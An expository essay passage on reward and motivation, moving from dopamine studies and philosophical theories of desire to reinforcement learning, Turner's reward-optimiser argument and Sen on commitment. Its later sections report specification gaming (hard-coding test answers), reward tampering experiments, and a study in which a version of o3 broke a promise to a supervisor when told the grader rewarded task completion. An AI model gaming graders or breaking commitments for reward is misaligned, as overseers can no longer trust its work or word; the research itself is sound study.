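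Even if the theory is right about these neurons, some dopamine signals may have nothing to do with reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied mice that had to tell sounds apart. In one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, dopamine signals reflected how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. Such a signal could strengthen a habit each time the animal repeats it, whether or not anything good follows.

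### Wanting without liking

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reviewed evidence that dopamine does not produce pleasure. They had used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats would not eat, and they would have starved next to food if the experimenters had not fed them by tube. But they still licked their lips when sugar water touched their tongues, as normal rats do, and gaped when they tasted something bitter. This suggests that rats with very little dopamine can still enjoy food.

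Berridge and Robinson concluded that the rats still "liked" sugar but no longer "wanted" it. They use quotation marks because neither state has to be conscious. "Wanting" here is a pull towards something rather than a considered wish to have it. Peciña and colleagues (2003) found the opposite pattern in mice with genetically raised dopamine. They ran to a sweet food more eagerly than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they tasted it.

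The evidence for "liking" depends on inferring pleasure from facial movements. This is reasonable because human babies make similar faces and a rat's movements change when it is full, but a reflex could produce some of these movements. The evidence for "wanting" is more direct. Both results make it risky to infer that an animal enjoys whatever it works to get, a mistake people made about Olds and Milner's rats.

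"Wanting" can also change without any new learning. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of extremely salty water, which the rats hated. They then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it. A stored estimate would still have been negative, so the rule in the table can't be the whole explanation. Juechems and Summerfield describe Berridge's proposal that the body's current needs strengthen or weaken the pull of a learned cue.

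Treating salt shortage as a separate state with its own estimate does not explain the result, because these rats had no experience of that state to learn from. Juechems and Summerfield add that a person's moods and moral attitudes also affect what she wants, and that it is odd to treat these as part of her environment. For example, a hamburger appeals less to a committed vegetarian, however hungry she is.

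### Schroeder's theory of desire

Berridge and Robinson separate pleasure from motivation. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks neither is the essence of desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later with Nomy Arpaly, he argues that desires are states of the brain's reward system. On this view, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened helps produce a learning signal.

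Pober explains the theory with Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a novice dancer. Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. On this theory, if his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or the approval it stands for. The signal lasts only a moment, but the desire is the lasting arrangement of his brain that produces such signals, so he has it even when he is asleep.

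The theory gives a plausible result about Quinn's man who turns on radios. If he is only disposed to turn them on, and his reward system doesn't respond when he does, he doesn't desire that they be on. It also allows for unselfish desires, because nothing in it limits rewards to food and comfort. The reporter's brain may treat a kept promise as a reward. According to Pober, Schroeder would then expect her to feel slightly better when she sees signs that she is keeping it, but the pleasure would be an effect of the desire, not its object.

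The most basic objection is that Schroeder's argument uses "reward" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, a reward is something given to a person who wants it. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that this sense also seems to involve desert, or at least conscious work towards a goal. In the technical sense, a reward is whatever produces reinforcement. A science of reinforcement reveals the nature of desire only if the two kinds of reward are the same, which needs an argument. Schroeder can answer that states of the reward system cause the actions and feelings we associate with desire, so his identification of desire with reward doesn't depend on the word "reward".

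Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder has chosen the wrong ones. In one example, Marge has never eaten frogs' legs and finds the thought of them disgusting, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. In another, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but it turns out to be sickly sweet. Since Schroeder identifies desires with the states that respond to reward when it comes, he seems to imply that Marge desired frogs' legs all along and Homer didn't desire the chocolate.

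Schroeder can say that Marge desired a certain taste without knowing that frogs' legs had it, and that Homer desired a taste that the chocolate no longer gave him. This reply is consistent, but Pober has a stronger argument from timing. Desires lead people to seek things they don't yet have, while the brain can respond to receiving a reward only afterward. He therefore identifies desires with states that predict reward. Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Homer's case makes this objection less convincing, since it is natural to say that his desire rested on a mistake.

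The choice between these theories affects how we describe addiction. As Pober explains, Arpaly and Schroeder think an addict's brain consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. On their theory, this error is not part of his desires, so his behaviour doesn't come fully from them and he is less responsible for it. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is itself a desire. Both theories also depend on unsettled neuroscience. If Jeong and colleagues were right about dopamine, supporters would have to find another system that computes reward or give up the identification.

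### Sripada's valuationism

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, proposes valuationism as a replacement for the traditional explanation of action by beliefs and desires. According to *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, all action is based on value representations, which are roughly numerical, non-conceptual ratings of how good or bad each possible response is.

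A value representation is closer to an estimate in temporal-difference learning than to a person's values. It doesn't require concepts, so even a toddler can have one. It can also be inaccurate, and Sripada uses this to explain how we can criticise what people do and what they fail to notice.

The view fits evidence that the brain compares unlike things on a single scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. Juechems and Summerfield cite recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. These neurons respond to how much an offered drink is worth to the animal, regardless of its taste. But Juechems and Summerfield doubt that all choices work this way, and suggest that the brain tracks several needs separately and acts on the most urgent.

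Some choices are hard to explain if each option has a number. Suppose a shopper is undecided between a good, expensive camera and a cheaper, worse one. If the shop adds a third camera that is even better and more expensive, people tend to shift towards the first camera, which is now in the middle. The added camera shouldn't change which of the original two has the higher number. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) also questions whether there is a common currency, and *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* gives a further example. Someone choosing between a film by her favourite director and a highly rated film by a director she doesn't know has to compare her own experience with other people's descriptions, and she may not have both on the same scale.

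Critics also argue that people can act without consulting values. A reinforcement learning program can adjust its policy directly, making an action more likely whenever reward follows it, without storing any estimate of how good the action is. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such methods still need value for learning, though not for acting.

Sripada answers these criticisms in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*. He distinguishes a currency the brain uses to decide from one it uses to learn, and a currency for comparing options from one at a higher level. He also separates claims about mechanisms in the brain from economists' claims about how to represent choices, so he can't use a representation theorem to show that the brain contains numerical values. These distinctions make the common currency easier to defend,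 but they don't all help valuationism. If a habit needed values only while the person was learning it, she could now act on it without representing value, and not all action would rest on value representations.

### The puzzle of reward

De Font-Reaulx asks what in us would correspond to reward if people learn and act roughly as reinforcement learning describes. The reward has to be simple enough for innate mechanisms to supply, since an animal must be able to learn from it before it has learned anything else. But an ideal reinforcement learning agent also tries to maximise its total reward, so reward should be what we ultimately aim at. A burst of neural activity could serve as the learning signal, but few people ultimately aim at having such bursts. People do aim at their children's happiness, but that is far too complicated to be an innate signal.

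Wireheading is one test of any solution. If a surgeon offered the reporter a button that triggered her reward signals at full strength, she could reasonably refuse it, even though Olds and Milner's rats kept pressing their lever. The philosopher Robert Nozick described another test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Scientists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes in your brain and give you whatever experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you will believe the experiences are real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not only experience these things.

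People's answers partly reflect a preference for whatever life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave, and in some versions about half chose to stay. So the thought experiment doesn't prove that contact with reality matters more than experience. But many people refuse to enter the machine, and a theory of what we aim at has to explain their refusal.

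**Innate reinforcers.** On the view that de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, reward is the signal that certain things, such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm, trigger from birth. A banknote doesn't trigger it in a baby, but people learn to value banknotes because they lead to things that do. This view explains well how reward teaches, but as an account of what we aim at, it makes science and love merely means to more of these signals. The ideal life would be spent pressing the surgeon's button, and the experience machine would be nearly as good if it produced the same signals.

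A nativist could reply that an agent pursues what it has learned to expect reward from. The reporter has never pressed such a button, so her estimate of its reward is low, like that of a rat that hasn't yet found the lever. If inexperience explains her refusal, however, she should want to press the button once she understands exactly what it would do. Many people who understand this still don't want to press it.

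**Acquired goals.** Juechems and Summerfield start from the fact that nothing in nature awards points as a video game does. Animals only have sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and have to work out for themselves what these are worth. The authors suggest that animals compare their current state with a desired one, called a setpoint, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between them:

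reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose, for illustration, that an animal's setpoint for water is 10 and its current level is 4. Drinking three units reduces the distance from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If its level were 9, the same drink would take it to 12 and increase the distance from 1 to 2, so the reward would be −1. Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire setpoints for money, health, status and moral worth. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge each step by whether it brings her closer to that goal, without imagining every life she might lead.

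They support this with an experiment in which people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the rules paid people to keep the numbers balanced, and the animals were ultimately worth money. The experiment shows that the brain can track several quantities at once, but it doesn't show that the brain does this when one of them is moral worth.

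The view does better on both tests if goals concern the world. Neither pressing a button nor entering the experience machine makes the student a lawyer. But her brain can only compare its representations of where she is and where she wants to be. If the machine convinces her that she has qualified, the distance between them is zero and the reward is the same as if she had. To explain why she should refuse the machine, Juechems and Summerfield would have to add that she wants to be a lawyer, not merely to believe she is one.

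This account also has difficulty explaining where goals come from. In reinforcement learning, an agent adopts a goal because it expects reward for reaching it, but here reward depends on already having the goal. Juechems and Summerfield recognize this circularity. They mention that people may derive complex goals from simpler needs or pick them up from friends and advertising, but admit that they don't know how the brain computes them. De Font-Reaulx adds that an agent would need something to aim at in order to learn a new ultimate goal, and ultimate goals were supposed to provide that.

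### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's solution to the puzzle is that we learn from reward signals but aim at a different quantity, which he calls basic value and which the mind can't observe directly. The signals are evidence of basic value, just as the light that reaches the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. Someone who uses that light to judge a distance is making a judgment about the object, not about her retina. Similarly, someone who enjoys a friend's company learns that it is worth seeking, and she seeks the company rather than the signal.

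This explains how people can change what they want by thinking. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. No new reward signal is necessary, because other information also bears on basic value. The theory also explains why the reporter can refuse the surgeon's button. She knows that the electrode would produce the signal whatever she was doing, so she would learn nothing from it, just as an optical illusion doesn't mislead someone who knows its cause. The rats couldn't discount the signal this way, so they kept pressing.

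The experience machine is a harder case because the theory separates the signal from the target but doesn't determine what the target is. If friendship has basic value for someone, pleasant experiences of imaginary friends are misleading evidence, and she has reason to stay out. If pleasant experience itself has basic value for her, the machine gives her exactly what it seems to. Once she is inside and has forgotten the machine, she can't tell if the evidence is misleading.

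The theory also requires the signals to be right on average. De Font-Reaulx shows that if the signals are unbiased, ordinary temporal-difference learning can still reach correct estimates of basic value, at least in simple settings with a separate estimate for each state. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2. If half the doughnuts produce a signal of 0 and half produce 0.4, the errors cancel out over many trials. But if every doughnut produces a signal of 1 because the signal responds to sugar, the estimate rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1, as it did for the cheese, and gets further from 0.2 with more experience.

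De Font-Reaulx acknowledges this failure and gives the example of an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signal responds to sugar. Reading about calories might correct the estimate, but only if she has already learned that too many calories are bad for her, which she may have done through other signals, such as feeling unwell. If all her signals were biased the same way, she could not discover the bias from experience. De Font-Reaulx suggests that evolution has plausibly shaped our minds to interpret these signals in ways that steer us towards what is really good for us. He may be right about pain and fresh water, but evolution favours whatever leads to offspring, and a taste for sugar that helped our ancestors now makes many people ill.

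It is also unclear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that governs motivation in proportion to its size, and he denies that this commits him to a real property of goodness. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says we could fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. But if nothing is holy, no estimate of holiness is more accurate than another. If an electrode made Kurt feel that pressing a button was the holiest thing he could do, de Font-Reaulx could not say that the signal had misled Kurt about how holy pressing the button was.

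## Reward in machine learning

In machine learning, unlike in the brain, a programmer usually writes the rule that produces the reward signal. Some people claim that a designer can express any goal as a reward to be maximised. A separate claim is that a system trained on reward comes to aim at reward. Either claim could be true without the other, because whether a reward can express a goal does not determine what a system trained on that reward will aim at.

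### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, named the first claim the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Abel and colleagues asked whether Alice can always find a reward that makes Bob do the task. They considered Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on what is happening now.

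For some tasks, no such reward exists. Suppose Bob is a cleaning robot that alternates daily between the kitchen and the hall, regardless of what it does in either room. In each room it can sweep or mop. Alice wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which. Suppose she tries a reward of 3 for sweeping the kitchen, 1 for mopping the kitchen, 0 for sweeping the hall and 2 for mopping the hall.

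| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Reward over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep kitchen, mop hall | Yes | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Mop kitchen, sweep hall | Yes | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Sweep both | No | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Mop both | No | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The two acceptable policies earn 6 between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Other rewards would change the totals but keep them equal, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards exactly once. The acceptable policies therefore can't each earn more than either unacceptable one, since their combined total would then be higher. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it scales each room's rewards by the same factor under all four policies. Abel and colleagues say that rewards still can't express the task even if the robot's actions affect which room comes next.

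They also checked how common such tasks are. In small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does. But Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

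Another of their counterexamples concerns situations that never arise. Alice might want a robot that would mop the cellar if it were there, even though it never goes there. No reward can favour this robot over one that would sweep the cellar, because both do the same things and earn the same total. People do care about such differences, even if one could deny that Alice has a genuine goal here. The reporter's source, for example, might want her to be someone who would refuse a bonus for naming him, even if nobody ever offers her one.

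### Which goals a reward can express

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. It proves that a suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which guarantee a utility function u.

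The fifth axiom concerns time. For each step t that an agent might go through, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any histories A and B that could follow,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step in front of two histories can therefore shrink or remove the difference between their utilities, but can't reverse it. This follows from the axiom, which Bowling and colleagues state using only preferences between gambles.

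The reward follows from rearranging the equation. It implies that u(t, then A) − γ(t)u(A) is equal to u(t, then B) − γ(t)u(B). Since A and B could be any two histories, this quantity depends only on t. If we call it r(t), then

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Reinforcement learning maximises this kind of total.

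Alice's cleaning task violates the fifth axiom because her preference about the hall depends on what the robot did in the kitchen. She prefers that the robot mop the hall if it swept the kitchen, and sweep the hall if it mopped the kitchen.

Promises can do the same. The reporter ranks silence above naming the man for a bonus because she gave him her word, and she might have ranked them the other way if she hadn't. A Markov reward can't represent this unless the state includes her promise. The programmer who earlier modelled her with a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise had to assume such a state.

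### Richer states and several rewards

Defenders of the hypothesis can add the missing facts to the state. If the state in the hall includes what the robot did in the kitchen, Alice can give the robot a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the hall and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable policies then earn more than both unacceptable ones. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others resolved the counterexample in 2022 by constructing a richer state.

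If the state can include everything that has happened, the first four axioms are enough. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this makes the hypothesis trivially true for anyone who satisfies those axioms. The hypothesis is then about as informative as the claim that someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges maximises some utility function. Treating every history as a new state also makes learning very hard, because the agent hardly ever meets the same state twice.

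Other goals violate the older axioms, so a richer state may not help. Suppose a firm wants its driverless taxi to earn as much as possible while causing no more than one complaint a day on average. Driving fast earns £100 a day and causes two complaints, and driving slowly earns £60 and causes none. The firm prefers slow driving because fast driving breaks the limit. Now suppose that, under either plan, the taxi has an even chance of spending the day in the garage, earning nothing and causing no complaints. The fast plan now averages £50 and one complaint a day, so it is within the limit and earns more than the slow plan, which averages £30. The firm's preference has reversed only because both plans now include the same chance of a third outcome, and the independence axiom forbids such a reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate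 both independence and continuity.

The designer could give the taxi two reward signals, one for earnings and one for complaints. According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura proved in 2022 that rewards with several dimensions can express goals that a single number can't. This is a good reason to use several rewards, but it means that the reward hypothesis, which requires only one, is false for some goals. Limits on average harm are common in engineering and law. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that any goal that violates the axioms is irrational, but would need a further argument to show that everyone who sets such limits is irrational.

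Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same problem for completeness. If someone can't rank justice against happiness, any reward function will impose a ranking she doesn't have. They want designers to recognise what they give up by using a reward function, but don't propose abandoning rewards.

Even when a suitable reward exists, a designer may not be able to find it. It is hard to say, for example, how many points a household robot should lose for scuffing a wall. Abel and colleagues treat reward as Alice's way of conveying a task to Bob, and the proofs assume that Bob maximises whatever reward he gets. Theorems about preferences cannot establish whether training a machine on a reward produces anything like Bob.

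### How a reward changes a policy

Imagine a very simple robot that picks up rubbish and drops it either in a bin or on the floor. Its whole policy is one number, θ. It chooses the bin with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)),

so it starts with θ = 0 and uses the bin half the time. The programmer trains it with REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each attempt, the training program changes θ:

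θ ← θ + α × reward × (1 − p), if the robot used the bin;

θ ← θ − α × reward × p, if it used the floor.

Suppose the reward is 1 for the bin and 0 for the floor, and the learning rate α is 1.

| Attempt | Choice | Reward | θ afterwards | Chance of using the bin next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bin | 1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | Floor | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | Bin | 1 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 4 | Bin | 1 | 1.17 | 76% |

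The reward appears in the rule for changing θ, but the robot doesn't use it to choose actions. If the programmer now sets every reward to 0, θ stays at 1.17 and the robot keeps using the bin 76% of the time. An agent that used the bin to get reward would lose its reason for doing so once it noticed the change.

This robot is too simple to aim at anything. A large neural network trained by a similar rule might come to represent reward and act to get it, but the rule doesn't require this.

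### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce "reward optimizers", systems that aim mainly at reward. A reward optimizer, as he defines it, reliably chooses getting the reward over completing the task when it can have only one.

Suppose someone trains a more sophisticated robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. When the reward comes, the robot has probably been thinking about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens that thinking. Later, the robot learns enough about the world to work out what the button does. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself. It has never acted for the sake of the signal, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is. If it aims to get rubbish into bins, that is a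 reason not to press. Turner thinks this is also why people don't usually wirehead.

Turner argues that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without selecting systems that aim at reward, contrary to what many people assume. Turner's example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, though people don't mainly aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward.

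Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that if the theorems' conditions held for people, an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it. The conditions don't hold because real agents don't explore so thoroughly, and an agent that tried every possible action would soon take a fatal one.

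Turner also denies that a reward function is a kind of utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward changes the system that receives it. Designers often give small extra rewards to speed up learning, such as one for a robot turning towards the bin, but they don't think facing the bin is a good outcome. On Turner's account, unlike de Font-Reaulx's, reward can shape an agent's aims without being evidence of what to aim at.

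### Goal misgeneralisation

Turner's example of the red object resembles an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

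This is called goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal only during training. The reward function in CoinRun was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. The agent was not maximising its reward, because it missed rewards it could easily have obtained.

The experiment is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that training on reward always produces a system that aims at reward. The agent may have aimed to reach the end of the level, or it may only have had a habit of moving right, and in most levels these would look the same. The agent also knew nothing about how its training worked, so the experiment is poor evidence of how a system with that knowledge would behave.

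### Planning and prior knowledge

In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay was about methods that adjust a policy directly, as REINFORCE does. Some other systems use a model of the world to predict the results of their actions. A chess program that searches through possible continuations will sacrifice a piece if the sacrifice leads to a win, even though keeping its pieces has usually accompanied winning. Because it can plan, it depends much less on what accompanied reward in the past.

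In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, Seth Herd argues that the most capable AI systems will plan, and that they will maximise reward even more than people do unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Herd, who used to study dopamine and decision-making, thinks people also maximise reward but do it badly. On this view, someone refuses Nozick's experience machine because the thought of abandoning her family is so vivid and painful that it outweighs all the pleasures inside, and a better reasoner would be more likely to get in.

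Herd's explanation makes her refusal a kind of miscalculation. But she could agree, after careful calculation, that the machine would give her more reward, and still refuse because she cares about what happens to her family. Herd would have to show that she is mistaken about her own aims, and her planning ahead doesn't show that.

A system can also plan without planning to get reward. The chess program applies its scoring rule to the positions it considers, so it searches for positions in which it wins. A different program might predict its own reward and favour whatever would make that reward high, whether or not that meant winning at chess. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if it works mostly by searching explicitly for reward, but he denies that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, works this way.

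Language models raise a more serious difficulty for Turner's original argument. He assumed that a system would develop other aims before it knew what reward was. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its developers start to reward it. On an early attempt at a task, it may already reason about what the grader, a person or program, will score highly. If the attempt succeeds, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now accepts this and thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems seek reward, and may act accordingly.

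Imperfect grading makes the problem worse. If a grader sometimes rejects good answers and accepts bad ones, a system that works out what the grader will accept can earn more reward than one that does the task well. This is a better argument than the general appeal to selection, because the reward and the task diverge during training, when the difference can affect what the system learns. In CoinRun, they diverged only after training.

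### Specification gaming

By 2025, "reward hacking" by language models was common enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied that the term covers both specification gaming and increasing the reward signal for its own sake. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task's stated measure in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes certain tests might write the expected answers into the code without solving the problem.

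A model can game a specification without aiming at the signal. Training may have strengthened whatever makes tests pass, just as it strengthened the first robot's tendency to use the bin. Turner found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, cut corners quite often, but he thinks that what people have observed is almost entirely specification gaming. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards tampering with its own reward, and the model tampered in well under 1% of trials. This is some evidence that it had no strong drive to increase the signal. But Turner acknowledges that a system could choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering with anything.

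He has stated what would prove his prediction wrong. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a system would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, in many kinds of task, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. His 2022 definition of a reward optimiser required only the choice, so a system could meet that definition without refuting his prediction.

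### Evidence from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this reasoning mentions reward. In an example that OpenAI published, a model considering how to answer a board wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation" and used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably.

Remarks like this are hard to interpret. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. Even if it wants reward, it may want it only as a means to something else. OpenAI reports that several leading models reasoned about what the grader wanted at some stage of their training, without special prompting. But OpenAI considers such reasoning a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

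*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in July 2026, describes a better test. If a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims at reward behaves just like one that aims at the task. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training them further on invented documents, in which it rewarded behaviour that conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often each model did what the grader supposedly rewarded.

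In one situation, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a stage of training that focused on capabilities. This version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. The model often stated the basis for its choice in its written reasoning.

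The documents about honesty might have made the model more honest for some other reason, such as by mentioning honesty so often. Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same method had a much larger effect on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training to make it reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33% in the original model and 86% in the copy that had this training.

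These results count against the view that models merely repeat whatever earned reward in the past, since changing what they believed about the grader was enough to change what they did. The o3 result also comes close to Turner's original definition of a reward optimiser, because the model usually gave up completing the task when it believed that honesty earned the reward. But the test covered only one situation and an unfinished version of o3, and it didn't measure whether the model would influence the reward signal, so the result doesn't meet Turner's stricter conditions.

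The test also doesn't show why the model cared about the grader. A student may want high marks for their own sake or because she needs them to become a doctor. Similarly, OpenAI says that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and so protect some other aim. Its definition of reward-seeking covers both. Some people who saw o3's reasoning concluded that it just wanted reward in the current episode, and found this less worrying than a hidden long-term aim. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disputes this conclusion because "we can't tell what it is".

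A model might also, more innocently, take the grader's preferences as evidence of what it ought to do, as a new employee might learn from her first appraisal that the firm cares more about speed than she had thought. The researchers tried to make this less plausible by having the grader's preferences conflict with those of users and developers, but a model could still assume that the grader knows best.

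Under any of these explanations, whether the o3 version kept its promise depended mainly on what it believed the grader would reward, whereas a reporter committed to her promise would not think that a bigger bonus released her from it.

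## Commitment and maximisation

An agent that keeps a promise only while it expects a reward isn't bound by the promise. But a maximiser could also rank keeping promises highly for its own sake, and perhaps the reporter's commitment is no more than that. Much of the modern debate goes back to Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), which attacks the common assumption in economics that people pursue their own interest in every choice.

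### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two ways concern for others can affect a choice. If the thought of other people being tortured makes you ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, because you will feel better once it stops. If the thought leaves you feeling no worse, but you think torture is wrong and are willing to oppose it, you act from commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as writing that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

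Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. "The small one," the first boy says, and the second points out that he has it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys his friend's pleasure, he should be content now. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he ought to. *Sen's Apples* treats the case as commitment to a social norm, which people can bind themselves to follow even when this leaves them somewhat worse off.

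The two motives have different effects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both do so than if neither does. Suppose two photographers, Ana and Ben, have pictures of the same event and promise each other not to sell them before Friday.

| | Ben waits | Ben sells early |
|---|---|---|
| Ana waits | £300 each | Ana £0, Ben £400 |
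| Ana sells early | Ana £400, Ben £0 | £100 each |

Ana earns £100 more by selling early whether or not Ben waits, and the same is true of Ben. If both care only about their own income, they both sell early and get £100 each, when they could have had £300.

Suppose Ana feels sympathy, so that every pound Ben earns adds half as much to her welfare as a pound of her own. If Ben waits, waiting is worth 300 + 150 = 450 to her, and selling is worth 400. If Ben sells, waiting is worth 200 and selling is worth 150. She therefore waits in either case, and is better off for it. Sympathy has changed her payoffs, so she no longer faces a dilemma.

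If Ana acts from commitment, her welfare may still depend only on her own income. She waits because she promised to, even though she knows she would be better off selling. She might also feel proud of waiting, but that doesn't make her motive self-interested unless she waits in order to feel proud.

### One ranking or several

Under Hausman's definition of preference, commitment is just one influence on Ana's overall ranking, along with money and sympathy. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), he argues that economists need no other notion of preference, provided they also study what determines people's preferences.

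If breaking her promise counts as much as losing £150 in that ranking, selling early is worth 250 to her if Ben waits and −50 if he sells, while waiting is worth 300 and 0. She therefore prefers to wait whatever Ben does. The money payoffs still have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but her preferences don't, and game theorists define the dilemma by preferences.

This is a good way to predict what Ana will do, but it implies that she would break her promise and sell early for more than £150 extra. An economist could raise the figure, or make it infinite, to fit someone who would never break the promise. The figure would still not explain why the promise matters so much, or why she would owe Ben an apology if she broke it.

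In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposed instead to replace the single ranking of options with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. Ana could rank the four outcomes by her own income, by the two photographers' joint income, or by how well she treats Ben. She might think the last ranking is the best one to act on. If she sells early in a weak moment, she acts on the ranking by her own income instead of the one she thinks better.

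Hausman can also describe this case by saying that Ana preferred overall to sell but judged that she ought to have preferred to wait. He then needs a judgment about her preferences as well as the preferences themselves, which is close to what Sen wanted. But Watson's objection to higher-order desires also applies to Sen's higher-order rankings, since a ranking doesn't bind Ana just because it is about other rankings.

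### Building the promise into the outcome

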